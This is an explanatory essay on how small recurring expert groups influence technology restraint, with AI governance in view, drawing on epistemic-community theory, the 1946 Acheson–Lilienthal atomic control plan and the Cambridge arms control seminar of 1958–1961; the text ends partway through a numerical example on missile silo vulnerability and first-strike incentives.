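# Small Expert Groups and Limits on AI Development

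## What small expert groups are and how they are thought to influence policy

Since 1945, governments have accepted limits on several technologies they could have kept developing. They stopped most nuclear test explosions, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their missile defences. Biologists paused some of their own experiments on genes. In several of these cases, a few specialists had already met, sometimes for years, to work out what the danger was and what limits might reduce it. Historians disagree about how much those meetings mattered. AI researchers now hold similar meetings, and some have proposed limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The question in all these cases is whether a few specialists who keep meeting can produce limits that governments and companies accept.

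An expert group is a small set of specialists who meet to work on a shared problem, with or without an official mandate. An unofficial group cannot forbid anything, but it can produce a conceptual framework, a set of definitions and causal claims that policymakers can use to understand what the danger is and which limits would reduce it. Policymakers who act on the framework may choose restraint, which means deciding not to develop, test or deploy something feasible. Restraint sometimes takes the form of a moratorium, a temporary halt to a defined kind of work.

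### Kinds of expert body

A recurring group has a fairly stable membership and expects to meet again, which distinguishes it from most other ways experts try to influence policy. A one-off conference may bring together many more people and produce a statement, but afterwards nobody is responsible for revising it when critics find a flaw. The organisers of an open letter write a short text and collect signatures, perhaps thousands, from people who may never have spoken to each other. The letter can show how widely experts share a concern, but its signatories cannot negotiate its terms or work out how an inspector would check compliance.

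Official advisory panels differ from private groups because a government appoints their members, sets their questions and decides what to do with the answers. *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler's study of the experts behind nuclear arms control, lists eighteen members of the first President's Science Advisory Committee, which advised Dwight Eisenhower. Such a panel starts with the access to government that an independent group must find for itself, but it has less freedom to choose its problem.

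A mass movement relies on having many supporters, and its goals may differ from those of experts. The American peace movement of the late 1950s, whose main organisation was the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), hoped for disarmament, the reduction or abolition of weapons. The specialists Adler studied came to favour arms control, which is cooperation between adversaries to make war less likely or less destructive and does not have to involve removing any weapons. SANE still sometimes helped these specialists.

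Some expert groups bring together people from rival countries. Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts or former officials of different countries Track Two, and talks between governments Track One. People sometimes use "Track 1.5" for talks that serving officials attend in a private capacity. In a Track Two meeting, a participant can try out an idea that no government has endorsed, and the government at home can disown it if it goes badly. But participants can't commit a state to anything, so whatever they agree on has to reach officials afterwards through personal contacts, briefings or publications.

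### Epistemic communities

Most academic work on the influence of experts goes back to a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*, edited by the political scientist Peter Haas. In *Introduction*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in that domain. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things. The first is normative beliefs that give them a reason to act, such as the belief that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. The second is causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which results. The third is notions of validity, meaning their own criteria for deciding what counts as good evidence. The fourth is a policy enterprise, meaning that they direct their professional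 work at a common set of problems, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will benefit.

This combination distinguishes an epistemic community from a profession or an interest group. Economists as a whole form a profession, with common methods and a body of knowledge but no agreed policy aim. The Keynesians among them could form an epistemic community. An interest group has an aim but no common causal beliefs that evidence might overturn. Haas proposed a severe test. If anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. In his example, cetologists, industry managers and environmental campaigners all lobbied over whaling, but only the cetologists counted as an epistemic community.

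An expert group differs from an epistemic community. Haas's epistemic communities are networks that hold together through journals, conferences and joint research, and he states that their members need not meet regularly in any formal way. A small group that does meet may be the core of such a network, but it may also contain people from two rival networks, or people who agree on the science and little else. Evidence that epistemic communities have influenced policy is therefore only indirect evidence that small recurring groups do. The closest Haas comes to direct evidence is a finding he cites from the sociologist Diana Crane, who studied international scientific associations and concluded that political influence often came from an expert committee rather than the wider association.

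*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the concept of epistemic communities had developed little since the 1992 issue and that most studies had looked narrowly at scientists, often in a single case. A single success is weak evidence about causes, because whatever the researcher credits for it may have been present in failures too.

### From an idea to an institution

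Haas's explanation of why governments listen to expert groups starts from uncertainty. Leaders may lack information about the situation or the general knowledge to judge where a course of action would lead. In ordinary politics, a minister knows roughly who gains from a measure and which allies it will win. When the problem is a possible hole in the ozone layer, the minister may not know even that, and the ministry's routines may not help. The government then needs someone to explain the situation, and the explanation affects what it believes its own interests are.

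Adler turned this into a sequence with four steps.

The experts first invent a concept. They had unusual freedom to do this in nuclear strategy, because no two nuclear powers had fought a war and leaders could not learn from experience. Adler argues that leaders' expectations of such a war depended on abstract theories and models, which specialists supplied. Inventing a concept includes naming the problem. Adler and Haas (2009), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, the Spanish translation of their conclusion to the 1992 issue, give the example of international services such as telecommunications. Experts described these services as "trade", while others saw them as public or natural monopolies. The subject therefore went to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose purpose was to open markets. If a United Nations body for trade and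 development had taken it up instead, the result would probably have been more regulation.

Next, a government selects the concept. The choice is political, and the best-argued idea may not win. Haas reports that organisation theorists expect leaders to defer to whoever offers credible technical advice, while other political scientists expect them to defer only to advice that serves ends they already have. In Adler's case the experts were Americans, and their own government adopted their ideas as its basis for negotiation. The experts disagreed among themselves, and Adler describes several factions with common ground against outside rivals.

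The concept then spreads to other governments, partly through conferences and publications that lead specialists abroad to argue for it at home, and partly through diplomacy, when a state uses its power to promote the idea in negotiations. Adler and Haas suggest that the more influence a community gains in its own country, the more likely that country is to use its power on behalf of the community's ideas. As evidence, Adler traces how arms control ideas spread from the United States to the Soviet Union and into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

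Finally, institutions such as treaties, agencies and standard procedures keep an idea in use after its inventors have left, largely through habit and inertia. Governments went on following GATT's free-trade principles despite growing domestic pressure for protection, which Adler and Haas attribute partly to the economists who stayed on inside the American executive. They compare this persistence to the evolution of birds, which cannot go back and start again once their skeletons suit flight. They also warn that evolution is only a metaphor, since failed ideas do not die out and can be revived. After a disaster, a government may adopt a plan that persuaded nobody when a group of experts wrote it years earlier.

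Accounts differ on the order of the steps. Adler has retention and spread overlapping, at home and abroad, after a government has made its choice. Adler's joint conclusion with Haas puts the spread of ideas before selection. A group needs one powerful government if the first order is right, whereas under the second it can do better by cultivating specialists in several countries before any government has decided.

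Expert groups can influence policy in this way whether or not their ideas are correct or favour limits. Haas says his subject is the political influence of experts, not the quality of their advice. He cites Stephen Van Evera's work on the "cult of the offensive" before 1914 as a warning that shared beliefs can have disastrous results. He also mentions international commodity agreements, where the attempt at coordination collapsed after new knowledge convinced the parties that cooperation would bring no joint gains.

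### What smallness and regular meetings add, and what they risk

The case for meeting often in small numbers rests mostly on plausible mechanisms. People speak more candidly before fifteen colleagues than before an auditorium or a journalist, and a scientist can admit that a favourite proposal has a flaw. Repeated discussion gives members a shared vocabulary, which matters because two delegations can use a word like "stability" for years and mean different things by it. Trust grows as members see whose earlier claims held up, including, in Track Two talks, claims about the mood in their own capitals. A group that will meet again also has time to revise its ideas. Jerome Wiesner, later one of the American arms controllers, had directed the staff of the Gaither study, a 1957 official review of American defences. By his own account, which Adler quotes, the study's conclusions persuaded him that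 no defence effort could really protect the population in a global nuclear war, which a single afternoon's debate probably would not have done.

Haas adds that members benefit from their social ties, which give them a place to compare information and moral support for beliefs that may be unpopular outside the group. But he observes that these ties also strengthen commitment and keep people from later recanting what the group believes. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that members would leave the debate if the evidence turned against them. Both can be true of different groups, or of the same group at different times, but it can't be assumed that people who have spent years defending a position together would leave. Uniform opinion is therefore the first risk, and it is hard to detect from outside because a group will publish similar statements whether its members reasoned their way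 to agreement or stopped arguing.

Another worry is that sponsors, who pay for travel and meeting rooms and often support members' careers, may influence a group's conclusions. Haas reviews work on how funding agencies' preferences and the prospect of promotion affect which problems researchers choose. He does not think the bias is total, and cites corporate atmospheric scientists who stood by their findings on ozone against their company's immediate economic needs. Measurements could settle that question, however, while judgements about how a rival state or a future technology will behave leave more room for a sponsor's wishes.

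The public also does not elect such groups. Critics of technocracy, whom Haas also discusses, object that letting specialists decide reduces the public's access to power, and that specialists in one field may overlook other disciplines and the social purpose of the decision. Confidential meetings strengthen this objection. They help members think by letting them speak candidly, but they also keep outsiders from checking the members' reasoning.

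### Power and interest as the rival explanation

Realists in international relations theory hold that states pursue security and power in a world with no authority above them. Structural realists, following Kenneth Waltz, explain what states do mainly by how power is distributed among them. On this view, a government accepts a limit when the limit requires little sacrifice, preserves its advantage or restrains a rival more than itself. Realists see experts as supplying the language for such limits, and think that if those experts had never met, the government would have found other experts or other language.

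Haas himself provides some of the best support for this view. He accepts that leaders often seek advice to justify a policy they already want, that they may use data as an excuse to wait, and that they can blame the experts if things go wrong. He reports that studies of American science policy had found scientists' influence to be slight and short-lived. When experts split into factions, politics tended to settle the matter. Earlier research on cooperation between officials of different governments had found that such links weakened as an issue became more prominent, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to limit a technology as prominent as AI. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia ran cooperative nuclear programmes, many of which eventually faltered. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of those programmes, notes that the failures have often been blamed on high-level politics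 and changing national interests, and looks to a network of scientists and strategists to explain how the cooperation began. This suggests that ideas originate with experts but that power determines whether they last.

Adler and Haas reply that a state must decide what its interest is before it can pursue it, and that the distribution of power does not settle that decision. The same balance of power may allow several outcomes, and they argue that experts help determine which one governments reach. Haas adds that experts whom a leader consults for purely political reasons sometimes move policy towards goals the leader never had in mind.

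The dispute is partly empirical, and Haas describes how to investigate it. The researcher identifies the group's members and their beliefs, traces their contacts with decision-makers over time, and looks for credible alternatives that were dropped because of their influence. The researcher also compares countries where the group was and wasn't active, and the years before and after its activity. Timing is often the most useful clue. If a government held its position before it consulted the experts, the realist account is probably right. If a new concept appears first in the experts' papers and later in the government's negotiating position, while the balance of power has hardly changed, the realist account is harder to defend. Even then, it is difficult to establish what the government would have done without the experts, and this is the hardest part of the research.

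### Eight candidate conditions and five questions

The theory, its critics and the practical problems of making agreements suggest eight hypotheses about the conditions under which an expert group might succeed.

1. Uncertainty among decision-makers. Leaders who do not know which policy serves them have a reason to ask, and leaders with settled views have less.
2. Access to decision-makers. Some members hold advisory posts, or know the people who do.
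3. Agreement within the group. Open division lets politicians pick the expert they prefer, although Adler's factions managed with partial agreement.
4. A counterpart group on the other side. Specialists in the rival country or company can understand the proposal and argue for it at home.
5. Workable verification. Each party has some means of checking that the others are keeping the agreement.
6. Low cost of restraint. The parties give up little that they badly want, or have a substitute.
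7. A triggering event. An accident, a crisis or a discovery breaks institutional habit. The group's own findings may provide the shock.
8. Control of a bottleneck. A few people or organisations control something that everyone in the field needs, such as a material, a machine or research funding, and can enforce a limit without persuading everybody.

A group can work on its own unity, its contacts and its technical proposals for verification. It has much less influence over the sacrifices restraint requires or when a crisis comes. If those outside circumstances explain most of the successes, the realist account is better supported, and the experts' contribution is limited to having a plan ready.

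Comparing groups as different as nuclear physicists and AI executives requires asking the same five questions about each: who met, what framework they produced, what restraint they proposed, who adopted it, and what it changed. The last two are easy to confuse. A state may adopt a proposal to give up a weapon it had already decided not to build, which changes nothing. Proposals that no government adopts sometimes change what researchers are willing to do in their own laboratories.

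## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, a few of the scientists building one in the United States worried about the arms race that might follow the war. The Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, had just concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. After the physicist Arthur Compton reported this to the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, seven scientists there formed a committee under James Franck. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the committee's report, which was finished on 11 June, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

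The Franck Report, formally the Manhattan Project's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), argued that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, because scientists abroad already knew the basic physics. It warned that without international control, an arms race would begin as soon as other countries learned of the weapon, and that surprise use might ruin the chances of an agreement. According to a Stanford University chronology, Franck's group wanted the bomb demonstrated to Japan first. The group worked for little more than a week, and Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed that it saw no alternative to using the bomb, a conclusion it had reached before the report arrived. The report did not become public until early 1946, after officials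 had censored some passages.

### Five consultants

The next group had an official mandate. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the United States needed a proposal to present there. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee chaired by his under secretary, Dean Acheson, and on 23 January 1946 the committee gave the work to a board of five consultants. The chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory; Chester Barnard, a telephone company president; Charles Thomas, a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto; and Harry Winne of General Electric.

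In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the episode written with AI in mind, Zaidi and Dafoe write that Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and drafted most of the plan. They also claim that his colleagues knew little or nothing about atomic energy, but this can't be true of Thomas, who had been the chemical adviser to the Manhattan Project.

The five worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks. They toured Oak Ridge, where the United States enriched its uranium, and Los Alamos, and from 25 February they met almost continuously. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, describes how they began far apart, expecting only to list options with their strengths and weaknesses, and after a month agreed on the essentials of a plan. They believed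 that others who studied the facts as closely would have a similar experience. The report is a good description of what a small group can achieve by meeting constantly, but all five were Americans, and nobody repeated the exercise with Soviet colleagues.

### From inspection to ownership

The consultants unanimously concluded that it would not be enough for nations to promise not to build bombs and for international inspectors to check, which was the idea most people had at the time and the one the consultants started with. Civilian atomic programmes and bomb programmes share most of their steps, including mining uranium, refining it, and either enriching it or using it in a reactor to make plutonium. So an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what the owners intended to do with the product.

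Some of their objections were technical. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough, and they would need to know as much as the people running the plants. An agency that only inspected would fall behind technically, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

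Barnard and colleagues gave more weight to the human difficulties. They cited an estimate that guarding a single nationally run enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individuals as well as instruments. Few able scientists would want that job. Foreign officials would be questioning a country's citizens, which would challenge its good faith every day, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

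They based their approach on the physics and geology of uranium, the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could also become bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of both occurred only in special geological conditions. Whoever controlled uranium would therefore control atomic energy, at least for the next decade or two.

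The consultants then classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of three problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, or turning these into a weapon. Mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives were therefore dangerous. They considered medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers safe, along with small research reactors and, with more hesitation, some power reactors. They expected the classification to change as knowledge grew.

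The consultants proposed giving the dangerous activities to an international Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, operate the mines and production plants, conduct the weapons research, and license nations and companies to do the safer work. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would break the rules, and inspectors would not have to prove what the ore was for. The Authority's staff would also be developing the technology themselves, so they would recognise new dangers, and the work would attract better people than policing would. The Authority would still do some inspection, mainly of raw materials. The consultants suggested that it might ask an international court to request access to suspicious sites elsewhere.

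A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, and the consultants did not think the Authority could stop it by force. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a seizure would be an unmistakable warning and would leave other nations with similar facilities. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* they estimated that a country would need a year or more after the seizure to make enough bombs to influence a war. In that time the others could prepare, if necessary by taking over the plants on their own soil and building bombs too. The plan offered warning time but could not guarantee that nobody would ever build a bomb again. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

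The consultants left the timetable open. Control of raw materials had to come first, and the United States had to stop making bombs at some stage, but not as soon as the Authority opened. The consultants held that the order of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. Deferring these decisions allowed them to finish a design in seven weeks. It also left diplomats to settle how long the American monopoly on the bomb would last, which was probably the question that mattered most to the Soviet Union.

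### The trouble with denaturing

Power reactors were the weakest part of the division between safe and dangerous activities. The consultants justified leaving some of them under national control by relying on denaturing, which means mixing plutonium or uranium-235 with another isotope of the same element that spoils it for bombs but not for reactor fuel. Isotopes of one element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemical methods cannot separate them. To recover the bomb material, a government would need a plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The consultants thought that turning the fuel from one such reactor into a few weapons might take two or three years. They acknowledged that a country could remove the denaturant, and that future bomb designs might work despite it.

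Newspapers and other scientists questioned the idea of denaturing as soon as the State Department published the report in late March. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, convened twelve project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, and their statement appeared in a press release on 9 April (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). They estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. A country that already had such a plant would need only some months, so they thought it unwise to count on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They said that in some cases denaturing would make a bomb much less effective but not prevent it. They still expected the technique to help as one part of the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing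 a speculative technical fix that has not worked out, and think people could plausibly have foreseen this at the time.

This criticism doesn't weaken the argument for international ownership of mines and enrichment plants, which never depended on denaturing. Small research reactors also remain fairly safe because they contain so little material. But the consultants had expected about half of all atomic power to come from reactors in national or private hands, and without denaturing the Authority would have had to run nearly all of those reactors. Governments and companies would have been much less willing to accept that.

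### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch had the power to make policy, and he refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He chose advisers from among his friends and associates, few of whom knew much about atomic energy. On 14 June he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

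Baruch's plan kept the Authority but gave it a smaller role, leaving much of the mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no veto for any country over atomic matters. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto its decisions, and losing that power over atomic matters would have left the Soviet Union unable to block sanctions against itself. As a first step, Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources.

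Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically irrelevant, as did several Americans at the time, including Acheson. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by declaring war, and no vote in the Security Council could stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

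The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counter-proposal on 19 June. It would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any. States would punish violations under their own laws, and the veto would remain. The proposal resembled an idea the consultants had rejected at the start, that states would promise not to make bombs but keep control of their atomic industries. Historians believe that the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept.

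In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. No such scheme could work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention amounted to a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their bomb programmes throughout the negotiations, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Why it failed

A more tactful negotiator than Baruch might have had a longer discussion with the Soviet delegation, but there is little sign that he would have got an agreement. Baruch is the easiest person to blame because he made an already demanding plan more threatening and spent months defending its least important provision, the one on the veto. Wallace had a better criticism. He said the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium resources and of its scientific progress,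 and Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. But much of that imbalance was already in the consultants' report, which also put raw materials first and reassured American readers that the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed during the transition. The consultants had left the sequence partly open to negotiation, and Baruch made it more rigid.

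The evidence about Stalin is the main reason to doubt that the plan could have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think he was unlikely to have accepted any form of international control. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko, who took part in the negotiations, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either. Gromyko's account is retrospective, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American.

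American officials were reluctant too, partly because they expected their monopoly to last. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was counting on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and few people could challenge his estimate because the effort was secret. The scientists who had predicted a Soviet bomb within a few years were right. By mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, while Baruch and his team preferred no deal to further concessions. At the end of 1946 the United States had about seven bombs, a number that even military planners did not know.

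All this supports the realist view that governments accept limits only when the limits suit them. Still, the experts changed what Washington proposed. In late 1945 Byrnes had adopted a plan by the science administrator Vannevar Bush that relied on UN inspection in stages. Six months later the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous activities, an idea that came from the consultants. The consultants had access to government, they agreed with one another, and Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger. They had no counterparts in Moscow, where Stalin personally decided atomic policy and even his diplomats had little freedom.

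Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. Any monitoring thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked like a threat to the survival of the Soviet state. They think success would have required a much more drastic change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two countries. They also conclude that technical experts can greatly influence proposals but need political skill to get them adopted. Truman thought Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy, and the atomic scientists had no effective response when Baruch took over the plan.

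Parts of this reading are open to dispute. Historians disagree about whether Baruch meant his plan seriously or as propaganda, and about how far the discovery of Soviet spies damaged American trust. "Overdetermined" is also a strong word for causes that influenced one another, as Zaidi and Dafoe say these did. If Stalin wanted a bomb partly because Truman was keeping his, Soviet determination and American reluctance were not independent obstacles. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that the use of the bomb accelerated the Soviet project, which fits the Franck committee's warning. Their conclusion is therefore more convincing for the summer of 1946 than for the months before Hiroshima, although the prospects were poor before Hiroshima too. After the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to approach the Soviet Union about control, Roosevelt came to suspect that Bohr was a security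 risk.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences themselves. Private companies develop most AI, knowledge of it is widespread, and nuclear programmes are easier to monitor. More nuclear weapons also add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after absorbing an attack, and Zaidi and Dafoe saw no similar plateau for AI. These differences make AI harder to control, but they also thought that the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other than those of 1946 had, and that their interests conflicted less.

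Other writers interested in AI have drawn different lessons. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and wants future agreements to make doing so easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Governments eventually adopted a partial approach. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and in 1957 governments set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear programmes that remain under national control. The five consultants had thought such inspection inadequate on its own. By 1957 three countries had the bomb, and some American specialists would soon turn from disarmament to arms control.

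## The Cambridge arms control seminar and the idea of stable deterrence, 1958–1961

Between 1958 and 1961 several dozen Americans, many of them professors in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked out how two hostile countries might keep their nuclear weapons and still make war less likely. They met in overlapping groups, and the one that lasted longest was a faculty seminar that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran together. Unlike the five consultants of 1946, who had wanted to take the dangerous parts of atomic energy away from governments, the Cambridge specialists assumed that governments would keep their bombs and asked which weapons would give neither side a reason to attack first.

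### Physicists, strategists and disarmers

The physicists had started in wartime laboratories, mainly MIT's Radiation Laboratory and the Manhattan Project, and many later worked on studies for the armed services. One study described in *The emergence of cooperation*, Project Charles, involved twenty or more physicists from MIT. It concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should begin doing so promptly.

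Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, had a similar career. He worked at Los Alamos for about a year, then on air defence, and from 1953 he served on a committee about ballistic missiles. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), he recalled visiting the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, during the Gaither study of 1957. The visitors concluded that after a surprise attack the command would be lucky to get a dozen properly equipped bombers into the air in the first several hours. Their leader, Robert Sprague, told General Curtis LeMay, who agreed but was not worried. LeMay expected intelligence to warn him of a Soviet attack, and then he would strike first. Sprague objected that this was not the president's policy, and LeMay answered that his job was to make it possible for the president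 to change his policy. If Wiesner's memory, almost thirty years later, was accurate, LeMay planned to strike first because his bombers were too vulnerable to wait for a Soviet attack. The Cambridge specialists went on to analyse this danger.

Wiesner also remembered Eisenhower taking him aside after the Gaither group presented its report. The president told him the scientists were working on the wrong problem. He said he wanted a nuclear test ban and a slower arms race, but nobody in the government would help him. The science advisory committee then became Eisenhower's main source of technical preparation for talks on test bans and surprise attack.

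The strategists came largely from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked mostly for the Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician there, had prompted two influential reports on how easily an enemy could destroy American bombers and missiles on the ground. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped to administer the Marshall Plan, spent time at RAND before joining Harvard's new Center for International Affairs in 1959. According to Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*, by the centre's historian David Atkinson, the centre's director, Robert Bowie, had run policy planning at the State Department and wanted professors to do the long-range research that officials had no time for. Henry Kissinger was his associate director.

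A third group favoured disarmament. *Insiders and outsiders* (Wilson, 2014) argues that arms control emerged when local disarmament advocates mixed with theorists of deterrence, and that it could have developed differently. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society near Boston, gave them somewhere to meet. *From the Archives* (Boyd, 2022) traces the Academy's involvement to 1958, when Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written most of the Franck Report, encouraged it to take up the subject. The resulting project on the technical problems of arms limitation ran until 1962.

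### The meetings of 1960

In the foreword to *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus*, Wiesner wrote that discussion groups had been meeting around Boston for two years and had found almost nothing to read on the subject. He thought this was because hardly anyone had studied it, not because of secrecy, since newspapers and technical journals were full of leaked military information.

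The journal's editor, Gerald Holton, set out to fill the gap. Wiesner chaired a board that included Bowie, Kissinger, the physicist Bernard Feld and the lawyer Louis Sohn. Donald Brennan, a mathematician at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, edited the issue. The contributors circulated drafts, and on 20 and 21 May 1960 most of them met about forty other specialists at a closed conference, whose participants included Wohlstetter, the former State Department official Paul Nitze and two colonels. The Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, paid for the conference and the issue. Holton chose only American contributors, partly because no treaty could succeed unless American policy advisers and the Senate accepted it. He invited foreign comments for the following issue.

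The Academy also organised a separate summer study, with several of the same people, at Endicott House, an MIT estate. It met through the summer and autumn of 1960. The physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf took part, as did Wiesner, Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist. The Academy printed a volume of their seminar notes, rough calculations and short papers, but few people ever saw it. Michael Krepon quotes from it in Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012). A shorter book from the study, the Twentieth Century Fund's *Arms reduction* (1961), reached the public.

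The Harvard–MIT faculty seminar lasted much longer than either of these projects. Schelling (1966) described it in a letter asking the Pentagon's research director to let a scientist from the Army's biological weapons laboratory attend a session. By then the seminar had met on alternate Monday nights during the academic year for over five years. Its members were faculty and visiting fellows from the two universities and a few people from private companies near Boston. The discussions were off the record, although a junior faculty member usually took minutes and sent them to the members. Schelling supposed that about half the members were consultants or advisers to some part of the defence establishment. He named the two universities' research centres as joint sponsors and mentioned no outside funder.

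His letter dates the seminar's start to about 1960, and Atkinson calls it new that autumn. But Erwin and Knox's *Records of the Carnegie Program & the California Seminar on Arms Control* states that the arms control seminar the California Institute of Technology began in the summer of 1960 was partly a copy of an existing Harvard–MIT seminar led by Kissinger. The seminar Schelling described may have grown out of one of the earlier Boston discussion groups. It was still active in 1974, when five of its members spoke at a public forum in Cambridge.

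### Arms control in place of disarmament

Schelling explained the theory most compactly in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005), which Daedalus first printed in its 1960 special issue. The United States and the Soviet Union already deterred each other by threatening to retaliate. Schelling accepted this deterrence and looked for ways to make it safer.

Advocates of disarmament treated every limited measure as a step towards a world with almost no weapons, so they could judge a proposal by whether it reduced the number of weapons. Schelling judged a measure by its effect on the danger of war, and thought the best one might involve fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones. He thought a good measure might raise spending, because missiles that could survive an attack were more expensive than those that could not, while officials still talked as if disarmament could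 only save money.

This approach depended on the enemies having some interests in common, and Schelling listed several. Both countries would gain if striking first became less advantageous. Neither wanted a war started by a false alarm or provoked by a third country. Both might save money by forgoing weapons that would cancel each other out. Neither had to trust the other for any of this. Ancient despots who hated one another, for example, had exchanged hostages and drunk from the same glass. He thought that pretending to trust might make it harder to see where the two countries' interests overlapped.

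Schelling saw each country's population as a hostage for its government's behaviour. He therefore considered the more "inhumane" weapons the more stabilising, a conclusion that shocked people who thought of disarmament as humane. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles threatens the enemy's ability to retaliate, which tempts both sides to fire first. A missile that can hit only cities is useless for a surprise attack but can still be used to punish one.

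The test was difficult to apply. A reconnaissance satellite might warn a defender or find targets for an attacker. A missile submarine was welcome if its main use was to survive and retaliate, but not if it could get close to the enemy's coast and strike without warning. Schelling acknowledged that experts would disagree about such questions, that few people even inside governments would follow the arguments, and that new technology might overturn the conclusions within a year. He also saw that a measure narrow enough to analyse properly might favour one side too much to be negotiable. Negotiators could offset some of the biases by combining many measures, but that made the analysis harder.

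### Vulnerable weapons and the reason to strike first

The central term in the theory is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. Strategic stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. An example with invented numbers shows how the two are connected.

Suppose that each side has 100 missiles in underground silos, each missile carries one warhead, and a warhead aimed at a silo has a 70 percent chance of destroying it. A country that fires all its missiles at the other's silos can expect to destroy 70 and leave 30. In calm times this would be foolish, because the attacker would have nothing left and 30 warheads could still ruin it. In a crisis, though, a government may believe that war is coming whatever it does. It would then expect to face 30 missiles instead of 100 if it struck first, and it might have only 30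 of its own if it waited. The other government can do the same calculation, and each knows that the other is doing it.

Suppose that both sides harden their silos, so that the probability falls to 0.2. A full first strike now leaves the other side with 80 missiles, so neither side gains much by striking first or loses much by waiting. A government that sees a doubtful signal on its radar can wait to find out what it is. A crisis is therefore much less dangerous, even though both sides have kept all their missiles.

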